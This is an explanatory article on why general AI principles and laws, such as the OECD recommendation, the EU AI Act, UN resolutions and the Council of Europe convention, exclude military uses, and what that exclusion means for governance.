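# Why general AI principles exclude military uses, and what the exclusion costs governance

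## What are AI principles, and how can they leave military uses out?

AI principles are published statements of how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Companies, governments and international bodies have issued many of them since the late 2010s, and most have no legal force. A typical list asks for fairness, transparency, safety, human oversight and accountability. Most of these texts, and some later laws, leave out military uses. This is called a military exclusion or carve-out. Armed forces have written their own AI principles, usually called defence principles. The best known are those of the US Department of Defense and NATO.

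Excluding military uses from AI principles mattered less when defence contractors built most military software to order. Now armed forces use the same general-purpose models as office workers, and the companies that make those models publish their own lists of forbidden uses. In 2026 a dispute over two of these limits led to a court case between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025).

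### Four kinds of rule

People often say "AI rules" for four quite different things.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary principles | International bodies, governments, companies | Nobody in law | Nobody, though a committee may report on progress |
| Binding law | Legislatures, or states by treaty | Everyone within its scope | Regulators and courts; for treaties, mostly the states themselves |
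| Procurement rules | A government, as a buyer | Its own agencies, and suppliers through their contracts | The agencies, which can refuse or end a contract |
| Company usage policy | The AI company | Its customers, through the terms of sale | The company, which can cut off access |

The best-known voluntary text is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD has 38 members, mostly rich countries, and the G20 drew its own AI principles from this text within weeks. Governments that sign up make a political commitment, and the others expect them to do their best to keep it. The only enforcement is that an OECD committee reports on their progress, which it first did in 2024.

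The EU AI Act of 2024 is a binding law that puts duties on those who sell or use AI systems in the European Union. The duties are heavier for riskier systems, and authorities can fine those who break them.

Procurement rules are less familiar, but they matter a great deal for military AI. The US example on the civilian side is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. It is addressed to government agencies and affects companies only when they bid for work. The Pentagon buys much of its AI under separate instructions. Its January 2026 AI strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Defense One, 2026). Such a clause lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's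 usage policy forbids it.

So a procurement rule and a usage policy can end up in the same contract and contradict each other. The usage policy may well be the stricter of the two, since a company is free to forbid things that are perfectly legal. It is also the easiest of the four to change, because the company that wrote it can rewrite it. (AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which cover how they test and safeguard models that could cause severe harm. Those are separate documents.)

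### Four ways to leave the military out

The plainest way to leave out military uses is an explicit scope clause. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Anyone can see the clause and argue about it.

Drafters can also limit a text's whole mandate to civilian matters. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), covers only systems "in the non-military domain". That phrase appears in a definition in the preamble, so a reader who starts at the numbered paragraphs will miss it. The United States proposed the resolution, and China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

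The OECD recommendation is an example of silence, because it doesn't mention armed forces or defence. Its duties fall on "AI actors", a term that covers any organisation that deploys or operates AI and, read literally, includes an air force that does so. The governments that signed it may not have intended this. The recommendation isn't legally binding, so no court will have to settle the question.

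A company ban has a different purpose from the other three, although it can leave a similar gap. When Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, it was refusing the work, not setting out how to do it with care. Such a ban is stronger than any principle while it lasts. But it contains no testing standard or rule on human oversight for the work it forbids, so it provides no rules to fall back on if the company drops the ban or the customer goes to a competitor.

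### Where the line falls

"Military", "defence" and "national security" differ in breadth, though drafters often list them together. "Military" most naturally means what armed forces do. "Defence" also covers the ministry, its research laboratories and its suppliers. "National security" is the broadest, since it also includes intelligence services and internal security work, whoever carries it out. A national security exclusion can therefore cover the surveillance of a country's own residents in peacetime.

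Even the narrower words are not entirely clear. While the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, ECNL (2022), a European organisation that works on civil society law, asked whether the proposed exclusion would cover activities without lethal force, such as peacekeeping and conflict prevention. It also asked about systems that private firms develop on their own initiative to sell to armies. The exclusion in the final text applies whatever type of entity is involved, which settles the question about private firms. *Recital 24*, an explanatory passage that accompanies the Act's articles, extends the exclusion beyond lethal force to "other AI systems in the context of military and defence activities". That wording is broad, but it does not name peacekeeping.

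The limits of "national security" are even harder to define. The Act applies to law enforcement and public security, so its scope depends heavily on how public security is distinguished from national security. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, treats that distinction as difficult in practice and warns of legal uncertainty. Suppose police use face recognition at a railway station after a terrorist threat. The Act applies in full if this counts as public security, but not at all if it counts as national security.

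An exclusion also needs a test for what it covers. The test can be who uses the system, what they use it for, or what the system is part of. The EU chose purpose, while the US purchasing memorandum combines the other two, as the law firm PilieroMazza explains in *OMB Issues Memoranda on Use and Acquisition of AI by Federal Agencies*. The memorandum does not apply to AI that agencies buy as a component of a "national security system" (a test of the product) or to the agencies of the intelligence community (a test of the user). Pentagon guidance governs national security systems instead, according to *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington.

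The choice of test changes which uses are excluded. A private company that writes targeting software is a civilian user, so the rules apply to it under a user test, but a purpose test excludes its software. An army that uses a chatbot to sift applications for clerical jobs is exempt under a user test. Its status under a purpose test is arguable, since hiring clerks is hardly a military purpose in the ordinary sense. Under a product test, the result depends on what the chatbot connects to. US law excludes some routine business software, such as payroll and personnel systems, from its definition of a national security system, so the chatbot might count as civilian even inside the Pentagon.

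Dual use makes all of this messier. A dual-use system is one with both civilian and military uses, as almost every general-purpose AI model has. The EU AI Act deals with such systems case by case:

- If a firm sells the same image-recognition system to the army and to the police, the firm must make the system comply with the Act. The army can still use it for military purposes outside the Act.
- If a firm builds a system only for civilians and the army takes it up, with or without changes, the army's use is outside the Act.
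- If a system built for the army moves to civilian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies, and whoever puts it to the new use must see that it complies.

A civilian product can therefore still have its safeguards when an army starts using it, but the Act does not require the army to keep them on.

### What armed forces use AI for

The uses are easiest to compare on a single scale, ordered by how directly the software's output leads to force.

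The low end of military AI use is office work, such as summarising documents, translating and ordering spare parts. DefenseMirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2026 strategy covers these "enterprise" functions alongside intelligence and warfighting, across a workforce of more than three million. Most users of military AI probably use it for this kind of office work.

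The next use is intelligence analysis, in which software sorts intercepted messages or picks out vehicles in satellite images, and an analyst decides what they mean. How close this is to violence depends on where the analysis goes, because the same finding can be included in a ministerial briefing or used to add a building to a target list.

Above that are decision-support systems, which propose targets or courses of action for a person to approve. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes them in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. They combine satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and phone signals, and give the commander analyses, recommendations and predictions. The ICRC accepts that they can reduce harm. Some armed forces already use software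 to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, as one input to the decision. But the ICRC is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, which gets worse under stress. It calls a person who launches an attack based only on the software's output a "human rubber stamp".

The autonomous weapon is at the top. Once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the soldier who activates it knows what kind of object will trigger a strike, such as something with the radar signature of a certain vehicle, but not which object it will be, or exactly when or where the strike will happen. A weapon can fit this definition without using AI, as land mines do, and so do the automatic guns that defend ships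 against incoming missiles.

US policy uses nearly the same definition and distinguishes two related categories, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes. An operator can monitor a human-supervised weapon and stop its attack. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a "fire and forget" missile, attacks only targets that a person has selected. The United States does not prohibit any of these, contrary to several news reports.

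Most public argument and the most detailed rules concern weapons that attack without a person approving the target. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not apply to systems that are not weapons, and the ICRC excludes decision-support tools from its analysis of autonomous weapons. The distinction is clear on paper, because a person approves the target when a decision-support tool is used but not when an autonomous weapon is. In practice, the difference is much smaller if that person has a few seconds for each approval and no way to check the target.

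A single product can also sit at several points on the scale. When Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced the Pentagon's chatbot platform GenAI.mil in December 2025, he said staff could use it to format documents and to analyse video or imagery. A rule that treats "the model" as either military or civilian is hard to apply to such a tool.

### What the law of war requires

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs who and what may be attacked and with what precautions. It applies to every means of warfare, with or without AI. Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. An object's status can change by the hour. In the ICRC's example, a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry troops to the front is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attackers expect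 it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose the means of attack that spares civilians most, to give warning where circumstances permit, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Weapons review requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC holds that this duty also covers AI systems that influence how forces use their weapons, which would include many decision-support systems.

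The main treaty for these rules is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel and India did not sign. The ICRC also considers distinction, proportionality and precaution to be customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the treaty. The treaty's duty to review new weapons applies only to states that joined it, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

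In the ICRC's view, these legal duties fall on the people who use a system, and a commander cannot leave the legal judgment to software. The rules above mostly govern attacks in an armed conflict, so they barely apply to AI that screens recruits or monitors a population in peacetime.

The laws of war affect AI suppliers in a way that few of them probably considered when they wrote their principles. Technology companies and their staff normally count as civilian and are protected from attack, but the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* explains that they can lose this protection. A company's infrastructure becomes a military objective if a warring party uses it to make an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would give the other side a definite advantage. A data centre that runs AI models for both an army and a hospital could meet that test.

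## Which general AI principles exclude military uses, and in what words?

Three of the best-known general texts on AI contain no military exclusion: the OECD recommendation, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and the G7 governments' 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, usually called the Hiroshima code.

The other major texts also have exclusions, and their wording differs enough to change who is exempt. The UN General Assembly limited its first AI resolution to civilian matters, and did the same in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance. Two of the texts are binding law: the EU AI Act, whose scope clause the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints in *Article 2 Scope*, and the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights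 organisation separate from the EU and with more members. In the United States, the White House budget office has exempted national security systems from its AI memoranda.

| Text | Date | Legal force | Words on scope | Type of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation | 2019, revised 2023 and 2024 | Voluntary | None on the military; calls on "all AI actors" | None (silence) |
| UNESCO recommendation | November 2021 | Voluntary | "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate" | None in words, but a limited mandate |
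| G7 Hiroshima code | October 2023 | Voluntary | None on the military; addresses developers of advanced AI | None (silence) |
| UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 | March 2024 | Not binding | "in the non-military domain" | Limited mandate |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | 2024 | Binding law | "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Scope clause, by purpose |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | Open for signature since September 2024 | Binds states that ratify it | Separate clauses on national security and national defence | Scope clauses, one optional and one total |
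| US budget office memoranda | April 2025 | Bind federal agencies | Exempt AI in a "national security system" | Scope clause, by product |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 | August 2025 | Sets the remit of two UN bodies | "limited to the non-military domain" | Limited mandate |

### The OECD and the G7

OECD governments have updated their AI principles twice without adding a military exclusion. In November 2023 they revised the definition of an AI system. In May 2024 they made larger changes, adding wording on misuse and disinformation and a new principle that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The Pentagon had adopted its own AI principles four years earlier, so military use was already a familiar subject.

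That doesn't prove the drafters meant to include armies, and they don't seem to have been thinking about armed forces at all. The OECD preamble cites earlier standards on privacy, digital security, consumer protection and responsible business conduct, but not the law of war. The half of the text on national policy covers research funding, labour markets and small firms.

Read literally, the recommendation's principle that people harmed by an AI system should get enough information to challenge its output would cover the crew of an enemy tank. No military will offer them that, but the principle makes sense for a recruit rejected by screening software or a soldier flagged by a fraud detector. Many of the duties also carry the qualifier "appropriate to the context", so a defence ministry could apply them to its personnel office, ignore them in its targeting cell, and still claim to be following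 the recommendation.

The Hiroshima code mentions weapons only as something a user might build with a model's help. Under the code, developers should test whether their models make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether they have offensive cyber capabilities. The code doesn't mention armed forces as customers. This omission probably matters less than the OECD's, because the code addresses whoever develops the model and much of the work comes before any sale. A company that follows it will have tested the model whether the buyer is a bank or a navy. The omission matters more if the company later builds a separate version for the navy and doesn't repeat the tests.

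### UNESCO on life-and-death decisions

UNESCO's recommendation is harder to classify. It covers ethical issues only within UNESCO's mandate of education, science, culture and communication. Its list of sensitive public uses of AI that need outside oversight includes law enforcement, welfare, employment, the media, health care and the courts, but not the armed forces.

Other passages support a broader reading. The recommendation addresses states as users of AI as well as regulators, and it has no scope clause exempting defence ministries. It lists "dual use" among the ethical issues, and one of its aims is to encourage the "peaceful use" of AI.

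Two sentences in the recommendation also bear directly on weapons without mentioning them. Under the first, "final human determination should apply" where a decision is irreversible or may involve life and death. Under the second, people should not, "as a rule", cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Both apply equally to a hospital that rations intensive care beds, which may be one reason governments with large armies could accept them.

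These sentences don't settle whether an autonomous weapon is acceptable. Critics can fairly argue that no person has made the final determination about who dies, since the soldier who activates the weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike. A defender would reply that a person made that decision by choosing the type of target, the area and the moment to switch the weapon on. The phrase "as a rule" also allows for exceptions without naming any. Decision-support systems easily meet the standard because a person approves each target, even when the approval is the kind of rubber stamp that worries the ICRC.

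UNESCO is firmer on surveillance. Its recommendation says, without the qualifier "as a rule", that states should not use AI for mass surveillance. But the whole recommendation is voluntary, and the United States was not a member of UNESCO when the member states adopted it.

### The UN's "non-military domain"

The UN General Assembly adopted its first AI resolution without a vote in March 2024. The resolution's limit to the non-military domain is part of its definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", the phrase used in most of the text. Paragraph 5 refers only to "artificial intelligence systems", where the Assembly calls on all states to stop using those that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. On a strictly literal reading, the definition doesn't apply to that paragraph, which would then cover military systems too.

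The co-sponsors probably did not intend this. A later paragraph encourages public awareness of the "appropriate civil use" of AI, which fits a text meant to cover only civilian matters. The resolution is also non-binding, as SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* notes, so no court will rule on it. But a campaigner quoting paragraph 5 to a defence ministry has a better textual case than the words "non-military domain" suggest.

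The 2025 resolution on the panel and the Dialogue limits both bodies to non-military subjects. A June 2025 draft used "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the two bodies. The next draft applied the limit to the resolution itself. The final wording also covers "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", so the panel's members cannot take up a military subject on their own initiative.

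The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and write an annual assessment. The Dialogue brings governments and others together once a year for up to two days. Neither body can make or enforce rules, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so the military exclusion removes shared evidence rather than regulation. The UN calls the panel an early-warning system, but the exclusion bars it from warning about military AI.

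The panel applied the limit in its first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report excludes military applications and lethal autonomous weapons, as well as the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military domain. It does cover such misuse by "non-State actors", which it lists among the subjects where the evidence is still too thin for firm conclusions.

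The military exclusion means that the panel can study a terrorist group's use of a model to design a pathogen, but not a state weapons programme's use of the same model for the same purpose. Yet much of the evidence a scientist would want, such as how far the model reduces the expertise needed, would be the same in both cases. The panel will have to decide how strictly to apply the exclusion in its first comprehensive report, which is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

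### Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act

Article 2(3) has three parts. Under the first, the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' competences over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work. This would matter even without the word "military", because it treats a private contractor working for an intelligence service the same as the service itself.

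The Act also exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as companies sell them, or anyone uses them, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It makes no difference whether the user has modified the system.

Few AI systems have only military uses, but "exclusively" narrows the clause much less than that suggests, because the words "in so far" tie the test to each act of selling or using a system, not to everything the system could do. The word constrains sellers far more than armies, since a firm that sells one system to both the army and the police must comply with the Act, while the army's own military use is exempt.

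Finally, Article 2(3) deals with systems that nobody has placed on the EU market. The Act normally applies to foreign providers and users when their system's output is used in the EU. Without an exception, the operator of an American system might have come under the Act because a European defence ministry received target analysis from it. Article 2(3) prevents this if the ministry uses the output exclusively for the excluded purposes.

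The opening sentence of Recital 24 excludes systems "if, and insofar as" they serve military, defence or national security purposes, and omits the article's word "exclusively". Recitals help courts to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so "exclusively" would prevail if the difference ever decided a case. Most of the rest of the recital covers the mixed cases described above. It also gives separate legal grounds for the military and national security exclusions, which suggests that the drafters saw them as two decisions.

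The clause also refers only to AI "systems", whereas Article 2(6), the exclusion for scientific research, covers "AI systems or AI models". The difference matters for general-purpose models, which the Act regulates separately from the systems that people build on them.

Excluded uses are exempt from the whole Act, including its prohibitions. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. A military intelligence unit that made such images to blackmail a foreign official could argue that its use was exclusively military and so outside the ban, although criminal law might still apply.

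The scope of the national security exclusion is less certain than the Act's text implies. Verfassungsblog raises the possibility that a future court ruling will bring the Act's scope back into line with existing EU case law. In cases about measures that imposed duties on private telecoms companies, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot exempt a measure from EU law merely by invoking national security. The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" looks like an attempt to avoid the same result for AI, but whether it will succeed is an open question.

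### The Council of Europe's two clauses

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law treats national security and national defence separately. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. A state may therefore choose whether to apply the convention to its intelligence services. If it doesn't, the article still includes the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions.

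Under Article 3(4), matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". This exclusion is neither optional nor conditional. International law still binds the armed forces, but the article does not mention it.

The convention therefore sets more expectations for a domestic spy agency than for an army. Military intelligence is harder to place, because a government could classify it as either national security or defence. If it chooses national security, the service is exempt but still expected to respect human rights and democratic institutions, whereas the convention sets no expectations for defence. The government will usually make that choice itself, at least at first.

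### The US memoranda

In April 2025, the US budget office issued two memoranda together, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. They exempt national security systems but not the Pentagon as such, so it is slightly misleading to call them the civilian-agency rules, as people often do.

An older statute on information security defines "national security system". The definition covers systems that agencies use for intelligence, for code-making and code-breaking related to national security, for commanding military forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. It also covers systems critical to directly fulfilling a military or intelligence mission, apart from routine administration, and systems that hold classified information under special procedures. That last category widens the exemption, because a general-purpose model can become part of a national security system once an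 agency moves it onto a classified network, even if staff only use it to summarise documents.

### What surveys of AI guidelines found

These are the most prominent texts, but companies, professional bodies and campaign groups have published hundreds more. Several research teams have surveyed them, mostly to find out which values they share.

| Survey | Documents | Categories of principle | Any category for weapons or war? |
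|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues, 2019 | 84 | 11 | No |
| Fjeld and colleagues, 2020 | 36 | 47, in 8 themes | No |
| Hagendorff, 2020 | 22 | About 20 issues | Yes, together with dual use and an AI arms race |
| Corrêa and colleagues, 2023 | 200 | 17 | No |

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena) found transparency in 73 of 84 documents, more than any other principle. War appeared only as a minor topic in its category for avoiding harm, where some guidelines mentioned cyberwarfare or dual use. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues) found fairness in all 36 of its documents. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues) had the largest sample of the three, and its 17 categories include intellectual property and children's rights but not weapons.

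The absence of a weapons category shows that weapons were not a common heading in the guidelines, but not how many guidelines mentioned them. The researchers grouped the documents' contents into broad values, so they could have placed a guideline's opposition to autonomous weapons under human control or avoiding harm.

Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* comes closest to a count, because it checks each document for specific issues. Fewer than half of the 22 guidelines it reviews touch on dual use, military uses or an arms race. The sample is small, and the paper groups those three subjects together, so the share that deals with military uses may be even lower. None of the four surveys separates guidelines that exclude military uses from guidelines that never mention them, so nobody has measured how common express exclusions are in most of the published texts. Silence on military uses seems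 much more common, if only because few voluntary guidelines have a scope clause.

### When a state has accepted both kinds of text

Many governments have endorsed both general and military AI principles, and at the UN they could do so within a single year. The General Assembly first took up military AI in 2024, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. That December it adopted the resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

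The December resolution on military AI clearly draws on the March resolution on civilian AI. Both list the same eleven stages in the life of an AI system, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", and both call for AI that is human-centric, safe, secure and trustworthy. The civilian resolution also calls for systems that are explainable, inclusive and protective of privacy, but the military definition omits these terms and adds "accountable".

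A state can support both resolutions without contradiction when a system is plainly civilian or plainly military, because one resolution covers civilian systems and the other covers military ones. This division works badly for general-purpose models, because a company that designs and trains one usually doesn't know whether the eventual user will be civilian or military. Both resolutions include design and development in their scope, but neither specifies which one applies to a model that has no domain yet.

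Texts that don't mention military use create a different problem, because commitments overlap. A government that follows the OECD recommendation and also has defence principles has made two sets of promises about the same air force. If both were treaties, lawyers could argue that the later or more specific one should prevail. Because these are political commitments, the government can follow its defence principles and explain that it never understood the OECD text to cover combat. Critics can answer that it had two opportunities to write that down, but neither side can make the other accept its reading.

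A military exclusion removes only the duties in the text that contains it. In its resolution on military AI, the UN General Assembly affirmed that both international human rights law and international humanitarian law apply to military AI at every stage. A state that voted for that resolution cannot easily argue that the phrase "non-military domain" in the March resolution exempts its army from human rights law.

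Whether an exclusion also covers intelligence services depends on its wording. The UN's first resolution excludes only the military domain, so it applies to a civilian intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor the population. UNESCO's recommendation also advises against such monitoring, but both texts are voluntary. The EU AI Act is binding, but it exempts the agency when the purpose is exclusively national security. The Council of Europe's convention lets the state choose whether the treaty's rules apply to the agency.

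## Why were military uses left out?

European drafters officially gave two reasons: that their organisations had no authority over defence or national security, and that international law was better suited than AI rules to governing the use of force. Three other explanations are plausible, though they are mostly inferences about motive: separate arms-control talks already covered the military, armed forces need secrecy, and governments would not have signed a text that bound their armies. The best evidence on all five comes from the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention, because several drafts of each are public.

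### How the AI Act's exclusion grew

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and had no exclusion for national security. A recital narrowed the military exclusion to uses under the exclusive remit of the EU's common foreign and security policy. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* points out that the treaty provisions on that policy never define "military purposes".

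Slovenia added a national security exclusion to the draft AI Act in late 2021, while it chaired the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate EU laws. Eighteen governments had sent written comments on the proposal. The compromise text discussed that November listed the exclusion as the main change to the Act's scope (Council of the EU, 2021).

Slovenia's progress report to the Council of the EU (2021) explained the exclusion of military uses by saying that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. That rule is in Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, but the report cited Article 4(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, presumably by mistake. The citation is awkward because that article lists the internal market among the subjects on which the EU and its members share power, and the AI Act is largely an internal market law.

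Member governments agreed their negotiating position on 18 November 2022 and unanimously adopted it at a formal vote on 6 December. By then the exclusion covered national security, defence and military purposes, according to eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*. Agence Europe reported that the exemptions confirmed "the will of a number of Member States", but did not name the states.

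The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, and it and the Council then had to agree on one text. They tried to settle the Act's scope on 2 and 3 October and failed, according to a note for ambassadors, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The note grouped national security with the Act's prohibitions and the rules for police, as one topic that needed political guidance. Governments may have traded concessions on one of these issues for concessions on another, though the note doesn't record such a deal. The negotiators settled the present clause in the final stages of the talks.

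*The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) traces the wording to an older dispute. In 2021 member governments put an almost identical exception into a draft law on electronic privacy. Vogiatzoglou reads this as their response to a defeat in the EU's Court of Justice the year before. The timing fits her inference, but the governments did not give this reason.

### How the Council of Europe's exclusion changed

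The Council of Europe's drafters changed their minds about defence at least twice, or appeared to.

| Draft | National defence | National security |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Excluded | Not named |
| July 2023 | No exclusion, but states may restrict the principles where existing law allows | Same as for defence |
| December 2023 | Excluded, as a separate proposal | Four competing versions |
| Final text, May 2024 | Excluded | States may choose not to apply the convention |

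Unlike the other versions, the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) would have applied to armies. A state could have limited the principles only as far as its own law and its international obligations already permitted. But the committee's chair had drafted these passages and the committee had not yet discussed them, so they don't show that governments ever accepted the idea.

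The wording on national security also became looser. Two of the four versions in the Council of Europe's December draft (2023) let a state exempt activities that protected "essential" national security interests "if" it conducted them in line with international law. The final text omits "essential" and replaces the condition with an "understanding" that the activities follow international law.

The drafts don't show who asked for these changes. The drafting sessions were confidential, and Stoyanova (2025) reports in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the committee's secretariat, when asked for more information, replied that the preparatory documents, including the states' positions, were not public. But Babická and Giacomin (2024), who work for the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, write in *Understanding the Scope of the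 Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that the European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion to match the AI Act. If they are right, the exclusion in the AI Act helped produce the one in the convention.

### Does the EU lack the power?

Lack of legal authority is the most defensible of the five reasons because it doesn't depend on any view about AI. If member states never gave the EU power over national security, the EU cannot regulate it, however good the rules would be.

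Nine governments made this argument in *La Quadrature du Net and Others*, the case Vogiatzoglou has in mind, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in October 2020. The case concerned national laws that made telecoms and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications and locations. The governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because the purpose was national security. The Court disagreed, holding that a national security purpose by itself "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

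The Court held that EU privacy law applies when a state makes companies store or hand over data. If the state's own services intercept communications without imposing duties on companies, national law and the European Convention on Human Rights apply instead.

The ruling still lets a state order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited time if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgments in Case C-623/17, Privacy International* (2020). This weakens the idea that intelligence services can work only if they are entirely exempt from EU law.

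Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) of the AI Act contradicts this case law by exempting national security work "regardless of the type of entity" that does it. She adds that the Court's rulings on the treaties outrank an ordinary EU law such as the Act.

Defenders of the clause have a good answer in the same judgment. The Court of Justice of the European Union compared the privacy law before it with a 1995 data protection law, whose exclusion applied no matter who processed the data. In 2006 the Court had accepted that this broader exclusion covered airlines that passed passenger data to foreign authorities. So the Court has treated the wording of an exclusion as decisive, and EU legislators chose the broad kind for the AI Act.

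Article 4(2) of the treaty did not force legislators to exempt private companies that work for intelligence services, but it may well have allowed them to. It therefore explains why some exclusion exists, but not why it is so broad. The breadth was a political choice.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has also limited how far the competence argument applies to armed forces, in a case from Slovenia itself. A non-commissioned officer spent seven days a month on continuous guard duty and wanted overtime pay for the hours when he was only on call. In July 2021, four months before Slovenia's compromise text, the Court held in its *Judgment in Case C-742/19* (2021) that soldiers are not permanently outside EU working-time law, because the exclusion depends on the activity. Military operations and operational training are excluded, but administration, maintenance, repair and health services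 are normally covered unless they form part of an operation.

By analogy, the EU could probably regulate the software that an army uses to schedule repairs or sift job applications. The analogy has limits, because working hours are very different from targeting, and the Court also said that EU rules must not hinder the armed forces' essential tasks. A defence ministry could argue that documentation and testing duties would hinder those tasks when it needed a system urgently.

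ECNL's broader objection is that the AI Act doesn't regulate security policy. In its view, the Act sets minimum standards for products on the European market, mostly for accuracy, robustness and security, and governments can then decide how to use those products. This argument is persuasive for the duties on sellers, but less so for the Act's prohibitions, which restrict what public authorities may do.

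Even a complete exclusion from the Act leaves other EU law in place. Vogiatzoglou notes that data protection law still applies to a national security system if, for example, internet providers originally collected the personal data in it.

### Does the Council of Europe's Statute forbid it?

According to the official explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024), the convention's drafters took the language of the defence clause from Article 1(d) of the Council's founding Statute, which places national defence outside the organisation's scope. The European Commission (2025) gave the same explanation when it proposed that the EU conclude the convention.

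Babická and Giacomin accept that the Council of Europe's Statute gives it no authority over weaponry, alliances or the conduct of military operations. But they argue that the Statute does give it authority over human rights, and that its human rights rules have always applied to defence. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets states suspend some rights in wartime, which would be pointless if the convention did not apply to defence.

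This shows that a Council of Europe treaty can bind armies. A defender of the exclusion could still argue that new rules for how engineers design and test military systems come close to regulating weapons, while holding soldiers to existing human rights duties does not. The Statute seems a sound reason to exclude weapons and operations, but a weaker reason to exclude everything else a defence ministry does with AI.

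The explanatory report says that a dual-use system stays within the convention as far as its intended uses are unrelated to national security, but it gives no matching explanation for defence. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022), Japan had already doubted that anyone could sharply separate intended applications while a system was still in design and development.

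### Is international law a better fit?

Slovenia's compromise text also justified the military exclusion by describing public international law as "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. Recital 24 of the final Act keeps this argument and extends it to defence. Neither text names international humanitarian law, although it is the part of international law that covers lethal force most extensively.

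The argument is strong for attacks. The AI Act is mainly a product safety law, and its lists of risky uses come from civilian activities such as recruitment, credit and policing. Nothing in it helps a commander decide whether the expected civilian harm from an attack is excessive. Humanitarian law has rules on that, and they apply whether or not the commander uses AI.

The phrase "other AI systems in the context of military activities" is a problem because humanitarian law applies mainly in armed conflict, and most military software also runs in peacetime. ECNL asked what would happen if soldiers on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission used face recognition with emotion detection on the local population. There might be no armed conflict there, so humanitarian law, which was supposed to fit better, might not apply.

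Humanitarian law also barely covers suppliers. Its duties fall on states and the people who fight, so a company does not usually break it by training a targeting tool on poor data. It has no general requirements for documentation, data quality or incident reports. The main exception is the duty to review new weapons, but that duty sets no error rate or testing method.

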